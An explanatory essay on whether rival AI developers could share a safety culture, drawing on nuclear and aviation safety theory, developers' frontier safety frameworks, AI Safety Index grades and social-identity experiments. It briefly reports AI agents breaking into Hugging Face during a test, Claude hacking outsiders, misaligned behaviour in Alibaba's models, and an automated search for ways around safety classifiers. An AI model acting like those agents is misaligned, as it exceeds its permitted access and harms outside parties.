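# Building a shared safety culture across AI developers with differing organisational norms

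## What is a safety culture, and what would it mean for rival companies to share one?

A safety culture is the shared assumptions, values and habits that determine how much weight safety gets in an organisation's everyday choices. It shows in whether a technician admits a mistake, whether a manager accepts a delay, and what colleagues think of the person who asked for it. The idea comes from nuclear power, and by the late 1990s it had spread to aviation, railways, shipping and other industries in which an accident can kill people outside the company.

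Researchers have since argued that AI developers, the companies that train general-purpose AI models, need a safety culture too. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are among the best known. These companies have different founders, business models and habits, and they compete for customers and staff. Whether they could still share a safety culture depends on how the term is defined.

### Where the term comes from

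After a reactor at Chernobyl exploded in 1986, the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), an expert panel that advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, introduced the term "safety culture" in its report on the review meeting that followed. Two years later INSAG made safety culture a basic principle of nuclear management, but it still had not settled what the term meant or how to tell whether a plant had a safety culture. The panel took up both questions in *Safety Culture* (1991), known as INSAG-4.

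INSAG defined a safety culture as the traits and attitudes, in organisations and individuals, that make the safety of a nuclear plant "an overriding priority" and ensure that safety issues "receive the attention warranted by their significance". The IAEA later broadened the definition. Its 2016 version, which ICRPaedia's *Safety culture* (2019) reproduces, covers protection and safety in general and no longer mentions nuclear plants.

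Attitudes are hard to inspect, but INSAG reasoned that they leave signs and told organisations to look for those. Its questions included whether staff follow the procedure when a quicker method is available, whether workmates respect someone who is careful, and how a manager talks to worried staff when a reactor restart is delayed for safety reasons. INSAG held that good practices are not enough if people carry them out mechanically. It also expected every organisation to reply that it did all this already, so it offered the questions as an aid to self-examination and warned against treating them as a yes/no checklist.

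### Visible practices, stated values, unspoken assumptions

Edgar Schein, an organisational psychologist, had already given a general account of culture in *Coming to a New Awareness of Organizational Culture* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 1984). He distinguished between artefacts, which an outsider can see and hear (offices, dress, documents, routines), the values that members give as their reasons, and the basic assumptions they no longer notice they hold. For Schein, the assumptions are the culture proper, and they begin as values. A founder urges a way of working, people try it, and it keeps solving their problem until nobody thinks of it as a choice. If an outsider then questions it, people refuse to discuss it or think the outsider ignorant or mad.

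Meta, which trains AI models as well as running Facebook and Instagram, offers an example at each level. The visible one is the name its chief operating officer gave her conference room, "Only Good News", as recounted in *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), a paper on what AI companies could learn from industrial disasters. The name alone proves little, since it may have begun as a joke, and Schein warned that artefacts are easy to collect and hard to interpret. Facebook's early motto, "move fast and break things", is a stated value. An observer has to infer the unspoken assumption. Frances Haugen, a former employee, testified in 2021 that the company systematically ignored its own researchers' findings about Instagram's effect on the mental health of teenage girls. If her account is right, people there worked on the unwritten belief that a problem matters only when fixing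 it does not slow growth.

Unspoken assumptions can also support safety. The legal scholar Kolt (2024) points out that nobody asks a civil engineer for a "safe bridge", because safety is already part of what building a bridge means. He finds no such assumption in the AI industry, which in his judgement puts capability far ahead of safety. To identify underlying assumptions, Schein advised looking for places where conduct and official statements disagree. The web guide *Nuclear Safety Culture* quotes this advice for nuclear staff.

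### The parts of a working safety culture

James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester who studied human error, wanted something that managers could act on. In *Engineering a Safety Culture*, Reason (1997) called INSAG's definition a "motherhood" statement, an ideal without the means of reaching it. He proposed four components that together produce a fifth.

Four parts of a safety culture serve the fifth, an informed culture, in which the people who run a system have current knowledge of what its safety depends on. They can have it only if those closest to the hazards report errors and near misses, including their own, which requires a reporting culture. People report when they trust that nobody will use what they report against them. But a general amnesty would offend their colleagues, because a few acts, such as sabotage or working drunk, deserve punishment. A just culture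 therefore draws the line between honest error and misconduct where everyone can see it. In a flexible culture, authority passes during an emergency from senior managers to whoever knows most on the spot, and returns afterwards. A learning culture has the competence to draw the right conclusions from this information and the will to make large changes when those conclusions require them.

These parts depend on one another, and a weakness in one can be invisible from outside. In interviews for *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering* (2022), a systems engineer complained that other engineers might keep details from a safety team because they thought its members weren't technical enough. A company with this problem could have a safety team and a reporting process and still be badly informed. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) counts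 a culture in which people report hazards among the controls on an AI system, alongside technical design and regulation.

Reason's evidence that culture matters was a comparison of airlines. In 1995 a passenger's risk of being in an accident with at least one death varied by a factor of 42 between the world's carriers, from 1 in 260,000 at the worst to 1 in 11 million at the best, although they flew much the same aircraft with crews trained to similar standards. Reason judged that safety culture accounted for most of the gap. He granted that national and company resources play a part, but he did not separate their effect from that of culture. The comparison also doesn't show whether a survey of an airline's culture can predict its accidents.

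### Rules, practices and identity

Rival companies could share rules, practices or an identity, each harder to share than the one before. A rule is a written commitment, such as a promise to test every new model for certain dangers before release, and a chief executive can sign one quickly. Practices are what staff do on an ordinary working day, such as who reviews whose work, how engineers raise doubts and what happens to those doubts. They take time and money. An identity is the sense that "we are people who do it this way". Staff at different companies would have a common identity if they also saw themselves as members of one larger group, and a dual identity if they kept their loyalty to their own employer at the same time. Either would bring norms, which are expectations about conduct that members hold of one another and enforce, if only by disapproval.

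Reason agreed with the Dutch anthropologist Geert Hofstede that managers can change practices fairly easily, because they control the structures and systems that practices depend on. The collective values of adults also change, but seldom as anyone planned. The IAEA's *Developing Safety Culture in Nuclear Activities* (1998) describes a similar progression within a single organisation. At first the organisation treats safety as an outside demand and meets it with rules. Later, good safety performance becomes one of its own goals, and later still its people assume that they can always do better. An organisation may show traits of all these stages at once.

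Suppose two AI developers have both agreed not to release a new model until the safety team has finished its list of tests. At each company, two days before a launch, a tester sees the model do something odd that no test on the list covers, and she asks for another week. At the first company, the product manager sees that every test is complete and releases the model, as the rule allows. The tester keeps quiet the next time. At the second, the engineers who built the product support the tester because they would be ashamed to release something they did not understand. An outside auditor reading the two companies' documents could not tell them apart, but only the second company's staff think of caution as part of who they are.

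Organisations sometimes carry out safety checks without giving them enough time or acting on the results. *From Silos to Systems* (2024), a study of hazard analysis in AI product development, includes a scenario in which a safety filter turns out badly because the analyst responsible had too little time to review the dataset before launch. A consultant interviewed for *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering* said that some organisations carry out hazard analyses mainly to placate newer staff. Kroll and colleagues retell an example from banking. The risk department of Silicon Valley Bank ran a stress test with its own models and found that a rise in interest rates would hurt the bank's bond holdings. The bank lacked people who felt obliged to believe the result, and the department changed the model's assumptions. About two and a half years later, rates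 had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss, and a run by depositors destroyed it.

A strong identity does not guarantee safety either, because its effect depends on what the identity is built around. Reason (1998), in *Achieving a safe culture*, describes the Royal Navy of the later nineteenth century, which had no major war to fight and whose crews had little to do once steam replaced sail. Captains competed to command the shiniest ship, and promotion depended on the ship's appearance. The crews had shared practices and great pride, but they took watertight doors off their hinges and polished them until they no longer kept out water.

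### Why one company's culture concerns the others

In mining or construction, the person who makes a mistake is often the one it injures. Reason distinguished such accidents from organisational accidents, which are rare, have many causes spread across a company, and can devastate people who had no part in the work. Companies guard against organisational accidents with many layers of defence, from automatic shutdowns to training, and a single failure seldom gets through them all. Reason argued that only culture affects every layer, so a poor culture can open gaps throughout and, worse, leave known gaps unrepaired. AI can also harm people outside the companies that develop it, and Kolt names critical infrastructure and democratic institutions among the things at risk.

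Companies also lose when they don't share what they learn. Grigori Medvedev, a Soviet nuclear engineer whom Reason quotes, wrote that for 35 years people in the industry did not tell one another about accidents at their power stations, so nobody could apply the experience.

Reputation also links rival companies. According to Kroll and colleagues, the nuclear power, chemical, aviation and finance industries changed when companies recognised that their survival depended on safe practices. American nuclear utilities founded their own inspectorate, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Kroll and colleagues call recognition of this dependence uneven at best among technology companies and AI researchers. They also report critics' argument that self-regulation often serves to delay or weaken real oversight.

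Companies compete so fiercely for leading AI experts that the experts can choose their employer, and Kroll and colleagues note that some move because they judge a company serious, or unserious, about safety. People who change jobs take habits with them, as far as trade-secret law allows. Schein held that a culture needs a definable group whose members have faced significant problems together, seen how their solutions worked out and passed them on to newcomers, and that constant turnover leaves a group with a weak culture. By that test, a handful of young, rival companies seems unlikely to share a culture. But he also allowed that assumptions can come from an occupation, so that engineers or scientists share a culture wherever they work. Movement between employers may therefore give the occupation a shared culture, even though it weakens the culture of each company.

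### Whether anyone can build one

Reason thought that managers could engineer a safety culture by building and assembling its components. Kroll and colleagues warn against almost exactly this, drawing on the sociologist Susan Silbey's complaint that engineers treat culture like an operating system to be installed. They see culture as growing out of an organisation's history and distribution of power. It makes some actions thinkable and legitimate but does not ensure that they happen. An airline's culture may permit a junior pilot to overrule a senior one, but whether the junior's decision stands depends on the airline having already decided to accept a short-term loss to avoid a catastrophe. Similarly, if the company has not agreed in advance what kind of finding stops a launch, the tester who wants another week has to win the argument each time against people with a deadline.

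The two views are closer than they sound, as Kroll and colleagues' own best example suggests. Site reliability engineering, a discipline that Google engineers set out in a 2016 textbook, gives each online service an "error budget", an agreed amount of failure. When a service has used up its budget, new features wait. Leaders can override the rule, but doing so is deliberately difficult and requires staff to write an account of what happened. People designed this arrangement, starting with practices, and it made delay respectable, much as Reason would have predicted. It helped, though, that an outage costs the company money at once. Kroll and colleagues conclude that where safety runs against a company's interests, the commitment has to come from outside, for instance from regulation. Outside pressure also has limits. The forum essay *Carefully bootstrapped alignment is organizationally hard*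 argues that blanket restrictions imposed by a regulator might slow AI development but would do nothing to build a safety culture inside a laboratory.

David Manheim made an early case for a safety culture in AI in *Building a Culture of Safety for AI* (2023). He argued that audits, standards and risk analysis help people who care about safety to achieve it, but that most measures turn into box-ticking where people don't care, as when carmakers cheated on emissions tests. According to *From Silos to Systems*, hazard analysis could help build a safety culture, but a company will adopt it only if it already values safety and will pay for it. Reason argued that a company may start with the practices, because acting in a certain way can lead people to believe in it. Manheim was less confident that this would work for AI. Other industries build their cultures on checklists and drills against present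 dangers, which often threaten the workers themselves, whereas in 2023 he saw most AI risks as rare, in the future or borne by others. He hoped that audits and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) could replace some of that routine, and that audits would at least make it common knowledge which companies were careless. But a safety culture usually also requires agreement about what the dangers are, and Manheim found none in AI. People in the field had brought their habits from universities, where few researchers consider the risks of their own work, and from start-ups, which prize speed.

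## How do the norms of AI developers differ?

AI developers have different origins, which still influence what each of them permits. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others started OpenAI in 2015 as a non-profit laboratory to develop AI for everyone's benefit, and it later added a commercial arm to pay for that work. Some of its staff left to found Anthropic in 2021, and the two companies explain the split differently. Google DeepMind grew out of a London start-up that was founded in 2010 and bought by Google in 2014. Meta opened its AI laboratory in 2013 as part of a social-media business. Musk founded xAI, since renamed SpaceXAI, in 2023. Microsoft, a software company since 1975, has invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and also trains its own models.

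Former Google DeepMind and Meta researchers founded Mistral in Paris in 2023 to build models that anyone could download. Aidan Gomez, who had helped invent the design behind modern language models while at Google, co-founded Cohere in Toronto in 2019 to sell such models to businesses. In China, DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund in 2023 and Z.ai out of a research group at Tsinghua University in 2019, while the Qwen models come from the cloud division of the online retailer Alibaba.

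### Five norms compared

AI developers differ on who can stop a release, what they disclose about tests and incidents, how staff may speak in public and which risks they refuse to take. They also differ on whether to publish a model's weights, the numbers produced by training that let anyone who has them run and modify the model. Most of the evidence on nine of these developers comes from the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly assessment by the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI.

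| Company | Who can stop a release | Weights | Tests and incidents | Staff speech | Risks it treats as unacceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Closed | Risk report every three to six months | Published whistleblowing policy | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI, automated AI research |
| OpenAI | Leadership, which can overrule its safety advisers | Flagship models closed | Broad testing; regular reports on malicious use | Published whistleblowing policy | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement |
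| Google DeepMind | Unclear whether anyone can, against the executives | Flagship models closed | Less detail than the two above | Some policy details disclosed | Weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, misaligned AI |
| Meta | Board has no stated power to do so | Llama models open | More testing than before; thresholds undisclosed | Fair policy, but has enforced a non-disparagement agreement | Cyberattacks, weapons, loss of control |
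| xAI | No defined authority | Some older models open | Large gaps in testing | No published policy | Thresholds exist, but do not bind releases |
| Mistral | No published framework | Mostly open | Little | No published policy | None defined |
| DeepSeek | No published framework | Open | Little | No published policy | Left to government rules |
| Alibaba Cloud | No published framework | Mostly open | Reports misaligned behaviour in its models | Documented retaliation against a whistleblower | Left to government rules |
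| Z.ai | No published framework | Mostly open | More than its Chinese peers | No published policy | Left to government rules |

Even the clearest arrangement keeps the decision inside the company. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, decide together whether a model's risk assessment is good enough. The board and a separate trust must also approve if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models are just as dangerous. At OpenAI, leadership can override the recommendations of a Safety Advisory Group, and the Index's reviewers urged the company to remove that power.

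The companies differ more deeply over whether to publish weights, because publishing them limits which safeguards are possible. A company that keeps its weights private can monitor how people use a model, block dangerous requests and withdraw the model if something goes wrong, but it can do none of this for copies of published weights. Anthropic therefore treats guarding the weights as part of safety, whereas Mistral built its business on giving them away. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* (2026) reports that Mistral, after coming last in the Index, told the news agency AFP that the assessment did not suit its way of developing models. That objection is fair for safeguards that only a closed model can have, but a company that publishes weights can still publish its rules, as Meta has done.

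Anthropic makes the most specific promises about staff speech. Employees can report breaches of its policy anonymously, at least one executive outside the Responsible Scaling Officer's chain of command must receive the reports, and the board hears about them every quarter. Anthropic also promises not to use non-disparagement clauses to keep current or former staff from raising safety concerns. It shares its unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees, so many people could notice if the public version were misleading. The reviewers found neither a policy nor any reported case of retaliation at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, and they disagreed about how to grade companies with neither.

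Norms on military work can change quickly. Between 2024 and 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all dropped earlier bans on it, but they did not all adopt the same policy. Anthropic gave up a Pentagon contract rather than allow unrestricted use, citing domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Reviewers still criticised its military engagements, including a reported link to a strike on a school. xAI promised to supply the military "without ideological constraints". Mistral presents its defence work as a matter of European sovereignty and disclaims responsibility for how customers use its products.

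Microsoft and Cohere are not in the Index, but each published a framework in February 2025. Microsoft tracks whether its models could help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks, or act with advanced autonomy, and the executives responsible for AI governance make the final decision on release. Cohere wrote its framework around business customers. It focuses on harms they could face now, such as insecure code and discriminatory output, and gives far less attention to catastrophic risks.

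### One danger, three frameworks

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a frontier safety framework, a policy that sets out which model capabilities trigger which tests and safeguards. All three worry that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, but they classify that risk differently.

A model that could guide a biology graduate through making a known pathogen would probably reach the "High" level in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). That level covers meaningful help to novices, beyond what the tools of 2021 could give them, in creating known biological or chemical threats. A model crosses Anthropic's threshold for "non-novel" weapons if it significantly helps people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use weapons that could do catastrophic damage. The third version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier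 Safety Framework* (September 2025) defines its biological threshold by actors' resources instead of their education. A model reaches this "critical capability level" if it gives actors with low to medium resources enough help to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale.

Now suppose a model could help a well-funded team design a new pathogen. Anthropic asks whether the model could replace one of the few hundred leading specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit to develop a weapon whose effects could match or exceed those of COVID-19. OpenAI would call the model "Critical" if it enabled an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could carry out the whole process through connected equipment without human involvement. Google DeepMind has no biological level above the one for a model that helps a biology graduate, so both models would fall under that level.

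Developers also differ in what they require once a model crosses a risk threshold. OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before it releases a model rated High, and also during development for a model rated Critical, according to the passages quoted in *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025). OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It may relax these requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI dropped its "low" and "medium" levels in April 2025, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025).

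Anthropic separates what it will do from what it thinks every developer should do. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, lists protections that Anthropic promises to keep at its weapons thresholds whatever competitors do. They include classifiers (programs that screen requests and answers for dangerous content), controls on who may bypass them, and security for the model weights. For models that could help to create new weapons, Anthropic recommends that the industry protect weights at roughly the fourth of the think tank RAND's five security levels, which is strong enough to withstand capable state hackers. It does not promise to reach that standard alone, and has withdrawn its earlier pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards.

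Google DeepMind requires a safety case, a reasoned argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, which a governance body must approve before general release. It recommends security at about RAND's second level for the biological threshold. The Index's reviewers praised the company for tying its thresholds to RAND's scale but criticised it for having no clear decision-making authority and no audit.

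None of the three companies puts a number on the key word in its threshold, whether that word is "meaningful", "significantly" or "severe". The critic AI Lab Watch pointed out in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (2025) that OpenAI's High level could mean enabling 0.01 per cent of novices or all of them. Anthropic concedes that it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. Thresholds also change, as Anthropic's did for new weapons in May 2026. The same model could therefore count as dangerous at one company and acceptable at another without either company breaking its own rules.

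Anthropic has at least published a test of one of its safeguards. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records a goal of building an internal method that finds ways around its weapons classifiers as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic, which both set the goal and judged the result, announced in October that an automated system had met the goal nearly three months early, after comparing the system's results with the outsiders' from April to September.

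### The AI Safety Index

Seven specialists in AI and its governance graded nine companies for the summer 2026 edition of the Index. The reviewers included Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, Yi Zeng, who directs a safety institute in Beijing, and Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance programme at Oxford. Staff at the institute that publishes the Index gathered evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June 2026, mostly from public documents, benchmark results and news reports. They also sent each company 35 questions, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered. Reviewers graded the areas they knew best against fixed standards, weighing the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged their grades. It used the American university scale, with 4.0 for an A and zero for an F.

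| Company | Score | Overall | Safety frameworks | Governance and accountability | Information sharing | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B | B+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C | B- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | C- | B- | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | C- | D+ | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D- | F | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- | D- | D | F |
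| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | F | D- | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | D- | F |

The companies ranked in a similar order on the two remaining areas, risk assessment and current harms, except that xAI failed on current harms while the Chinese companies did somewhat better. All nine companies did worst on existential safety, their preparation for AI that could escape human control. The gaps between the leading three, Meta and the rest are large enough to be meaningful, unlike the 0.01-point gap between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud.

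Companies get better grades for documenting their practices. The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify what companies report about themselves, and that its focus on documented practices may undervalue safety culture. Publishing a policy can therefore improve a careless company's grade, and a careful company will look careless if it publishes little. Two indicators also measure a company's relations with the institute itself, namely whether it answered the survey and whether it endorsed a 2025 call, organised by the institute, to prohibit the development of superintelligence for the time being. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) notes that the scores do not certify how safely any model behaves in use.

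The institute explained China's national rules to reviewers so that they would not mistake Chinese companies' compliance for indifference. The reviewers still described leaving the most extreme risks entirely to government guidance as "complete passivity". Whether that criticism is fair depends on how well the rules work, which a company's grade does not measure.

### Documents and conduct

Developers' conduct can fall short of their written policies, and the Index contains several examples. OpenAI told the institute that outside testers finished their work only after the model had been widely used inside the company. If the model could do damage there, the tests came too late to prevent it. Meta has a reasonable whistleblowing policy, yet it enforced a non-disparagement agreement against a critic. The reviewers noted complaints of retaliation at Google DeepMind.

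Companies can also do more than their documents suggest. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (2026) that in November 2026 Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model until January and began moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said in an essay that no incident had prompted the delay. He considered six weeks substantial because only a few months often separate the leading American companies. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports from the same essay that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models, even though it had earlier loosened its written promise to pause. But the account is Amodei's own, and Anthropic had by then filed to sell shares to the public.

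OpenAI's conduct changed after the Index stopped collecting evidence. In August it announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in a coming model, Astra, the day after its staff had reached that conclusion. It then began to rewrite its framework and introduced monitoring that adds about 20 per cent in computing overhead (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). The breach, in which OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, makes it hard to tell how much of the change came from conviction and how much from embarrassment. But computing power is AI developers' scarcest resource, so OpenAI gave up something it wanted by using it for monitoring.

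People who agree about the facts can still judge them differently. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, calls Anthropic's safety culture "relatively strong" but inadequate. He relays an exchange in which a critic, Nathan Calvin, cited $500 billion in computing deals, among other things, and a letter to Congress, later walked back, that blamed a misconfiguration when Claude, Anthropic's model, hacked outsiders. Amodei responded with decisions that had cost the company money, such as strictly filtering biological questions and delaying a powerful model.

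Staff could say which list better describes ordinary working days, but nobody appears to have published a survey that asks employees of several AI developers the same questions about safety. The companies themselves answered the Index's questionnaire. The nearest research covers technology companies more broadly. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with people whose job was to bring ethical concerns into product development. These employees struggled to get attention in workplaces organised around launches, had little to show managers who wanted metrics, and lost their contacts whenever the company reorganised its teams. They often took a personal risk by raising a concern. The study shows how a sincere policy can fail to reach the people who build products, but it can't be used to rank developers such as Anthropic and Meta.

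Individual testimony fills part of the gap, but unevenly. Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's team on controlling future AI systems, wrote when he resigned in May 2024 that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products". People who resign in protest are unlikely to be typical of staff, and those who stay have reasons to keep quiet.

### Cultures inside one company

Leike was describing a conflict between teams, and a single grade or table row hides such conflicts. In *Cultures in Organizations* (1992), Joanne Martin, an organisational theorist at Stanford, distinguished three ways of studying a company's culture. An observer can look for beliefs that everyone shares (integration), for groups that agree among themselves but clash with one another (differentiation), or for people who are unsure what they believe and take different sides on different issues (fragmentation). Martin advised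 using all three, because each one alone misses much of what goes on.

Research, product and safety teams are obvious subcultures within an AI company. A researcher may see an unexpected model behaviour as a discovery, a product manager as a source of customer complaints, and a safety tester as a reason to wait. Each is doing their job well by their own team's standards.

In April 2023, Google combined two laboratories with different habits. Google Brain, part of the company in California since 2011, gave researchers wide freedom to choose their projects, and they could see their work enter products such as Google Translate. DeepMind, in London, ran large directed projects, such as the Go-playing program AlphaGo, and had tried for years to negotiate more independence from Google, without success. After OpenAI's ChatGPT became a rival to Google's products, Google put both laboratories under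 Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, and had them build a common model, Gemini.

Integration can be seen in Google DeepMind's single chief executive, its shared model and the safety framework it first published in 2024, after the merger. Differentiation can be seen in staff's older loyalties to Brain or DeepMind, and in the tension between a research laboratory and a parent company that needs products. Fragmentation is harder to see from outside, but disagreement over military work suggests some. The Index's reviewers reported dissent among Google DeepMind's employees over military contracts. A former Brain engineer and a DeepMind veteran might well agree about those contracts but disagree about how much research to publish.

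Google owned both laboratories and could order them to merge, which no one can do to OpenAI and Anthropic. But if an occupation can have its own culture, as Schein thought, safety researchers at rival developers may find it easier to agree with one another about when to delay a launch than with product managers at their own companies.

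## How do members of separate organisations come to see themselves as one group?

A safety researcher at OpenAI and another at Anthropic may agree about when to delay a launch and still see each other as competitors. For more than half a century, social psychologists have studied how people in separate groups come to share an identity. Their subjects have mostly been students, schoolboys and the staff of merged organisations.

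### Why people favour their own group

In the early 1970s, Henri Tajfel and his colleagues divided people into groups that meant almost nothing. *Social Identity Theory and Self-categorization Theory* (Hornsey, 2008) describes how the researchers asked participants to guess the number of dots on a page, then told them they were "overestimators" or "underestimators". In another experiment, the researchers assigned people to groups by coin toss. Participants didn't know who else was in their group and could not gain from how they shared out points between members of the two groups, yet they tended to give more to their own side. There was some evidence that they would accept fewer points for their own group if that widened its lead.

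Tajfel and his student John Turner explained this with social identity theory. Part of how people see themselves, their social identity, comes from the groups they belong to. People want to think well of themselves and therefore of their groups, which they can judge only by comparing them with others. Members of a low-ranking group can protect their pride by leaving, by comparing themselves with a weaker group, or by dismissing the scale on which they rank low. Mistral's complaint that the AI Safety Index did not suit its way of developing models fits the last of these, though it was also partly fair.

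Jaap Rabbie and his colleagues criticised Tajfel's account, arguing that participants favoured their own group because they expected its members to favour them in return. In one experiment the bias disappeared once researchers told participants plainly that their own rewards did not depend on other people's choices. In another it persisted even though participants knew that the other group was treating them fairly. If Tajfel was right, a shared name might do much to unite rival companies by itself, whereas Rabbie's account implies that people need a reason to expect something from the larger group. Hornsey reports that many theorists now see the two accounts as compatible, because people use signs of mutual dependence to decide who belongs together.

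Turner later explained that when people think of themselves as members of a group, they take its norms as a guide to how they should act and assume that other members do the same. A shared safety culture needs this sense of membership more than it needs friendliness. An engineer may like her counterparts at a rival company and still not tell them about the failures she finds. But if she thinks of herself as one of the people who investigate AI failures, and those people expect one another to report what they find, she has a reason to tell them.

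### Shared goals and shared groups

According to Brewer's summary in *Ingroup love or outgroup hate*, Muzafer Sherif theorised that groups form when people depend on one another to reach a common goal, and that relations between groups are competitive.

Sherif's best-known evidence came from a summer camp. In 1954 he and his colleagues brought 22 boys of about eleven to Robbers Cave State Park in Oklahoma, in two groups that at first did not know of each other. The boys named their groups the Rattlers and the Eagles. The staff set them against each other in a tournament for prizes, and the boys raided each other's cabins and burned a flag. Bringing the groups together for meals and films did not reduce the hostility. So the staff arranged problems that neither group could solve alone, such as a blocked water supply and a stalled truck that took all the boys to pull. By the end of the camp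 the Rattlers gave about 36 per cent of their friendship choices to Eagles, up from 6 per cent, and the Eagles gave about 23 per cent of theirs to Rattlers, up from about 8 per cent.

Later critics doubted that the boys had behaved so spontaneously. Michael Billig argued in 1976 that the staff were a third group with power over the other two. Gina Perry's *The Lost Boys* (2018) described how much the staff had done to provoke the boys, as well as a camp in New York State that Sherif had abandoned the year before. There the boys had made friends before he divided them, and they came to suspect the staff of causing the trouble meant to make them fight. That failure weakens the claim that competition is enough to make groups hostile. It also suggests that earlier friendships can withstand attempts to divide people, which is encouraging for AI, where many researchers at rival companies once worked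 together at Google or OpenAI.

Samuel Gaertner and John Dovidio thought that cooperation reduces hostility largely by changing whom people count as "us". Their common ingroup identity model, summarised in *Reducing Prejudice*, distinguishes four ways in which members of two groups can see themselves. They can see themselves as separate groups, which maintains the bias between them. They can see themselves as separate individuals, so that nobody counts as an insider. They can see themselves as one group, and then extend to former outsiders the favour that people normally show their own group. Or they can see themselves as two groups on one team, a dual identity in which both memberships matter at once.

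Gaertner, Mann and colleagues (1989), in *Reducing Intergroup Bias*, tested every arrangement except dual identity on 360 undergraduates. In groups of three, the students imagined that their plane had crashed in Minnesota in January. Each trio chose a name and agreed on a ranking of ten salvaged items by their value for survival. The experimenters then brought pairs of trios together and ran twenty sessions for each of the three arrangements.

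In the one-group arrangement, students from the two trios sat in alternate seats, chose a new joint name and agreed on a single answer. They could qualify for a $10 lottery only by beating another group of six, which the experimenters had invented. In the two-group arrangement, each trio kept its name and its side of the table and competed with the other. In the individual arrangement, the students took nicknames, sat at separate tables and competed alone. In each arrangement, 68 to 80 per cent of students said afterwards that it had felt the way the experimenters intended.

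| Arrangement | Rating of own trio (out of 7) | Rating of other trio | Gap | Votes for a leader from own trio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One group | 5.71 | 5.54 | 0.17 | 37% |
| Two groups | 5.80 | 5.31 | 0.49 | 53% |
| Separate individuals | 5.39 | 5.12 | 0.27 | 54% |

The ratings combine liking, honesty, cooperativeness and value to the discussion. The votes are for the person each student would want as leader in a real crash. They exclude students who chose themselves, so an unbiased group would pick someone from their own trio 40 per cent of the time. Merging the trios narrowed the gap in ratings mainly because students thought better of the other trio, whereas separating everyone narrowed it mainly because they thought less of their own. Separating everyone did not reduce the bias in the votes.

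The one-group students had also cooperated and had just heard they had won, so their goodwill might have come from success. Gaertner and colleagues replied that success should then have raised the students' opinion of their own trio as well, which it didn't. They also cited their earlier experiment, in which both sets of trios cooperated and only the seating differed. Students in alternate seats felt more like one group and voted with less bias. The reply is reasonable, but the larger experiment still combined a shared identity with a shared prize, and rival companies would have much less of a shared prize.

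Gaertner and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in working life. *Revisiting the Contact Hypothesis* (Gaertner et al., 1996) reviewed the evidence for the model, which came to include a survey of bank executives who had been through a merger. Dovidio and Gaertner group this survey with others of a multi-ethnic high school and of blended families, and report that cooperation reduces bias partly by changing how people see the groups. Surveys are open to a bias that the laboratory avoids, because executives who already felt at one with their new colleagues may have remembered the merger as more cooperative than it was.

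### What people stand to lose

Trios that have existed for a few minutes give up very little when they merge. In *Subgroup Relations*, Hornsey and Hogg (2000) studied humanities students and maths and science students, groups that had more of a past and shared the identity of university student. In their first experiment, 178 participants made decisions alone, without meeting anyone from the other group. The researchers made the university identity, the field of study, both or neither prominent in participants' minds. Bias was strongest when only the university identity was prominent and weakest when both were. A second experiment, with 135 participants, produced the same pattern.

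This seems to contradict Gaertner's result, since a common identity increased bias instead of reducing it. Social identity theory offers an explanation. If people value what sets their group apart, a reminder that everyone is simply a student threatens that difference, and they respond by insisting on it. Stone et al. (2007) note that other researchers have also found contexts in which a common identity increased bias, and that theorists attribute this to people's desire to keep their group distinct. The experiments also differed in method, since Gaertner's students worked together on a task while Hornsey and Hogg's only thought about a category.

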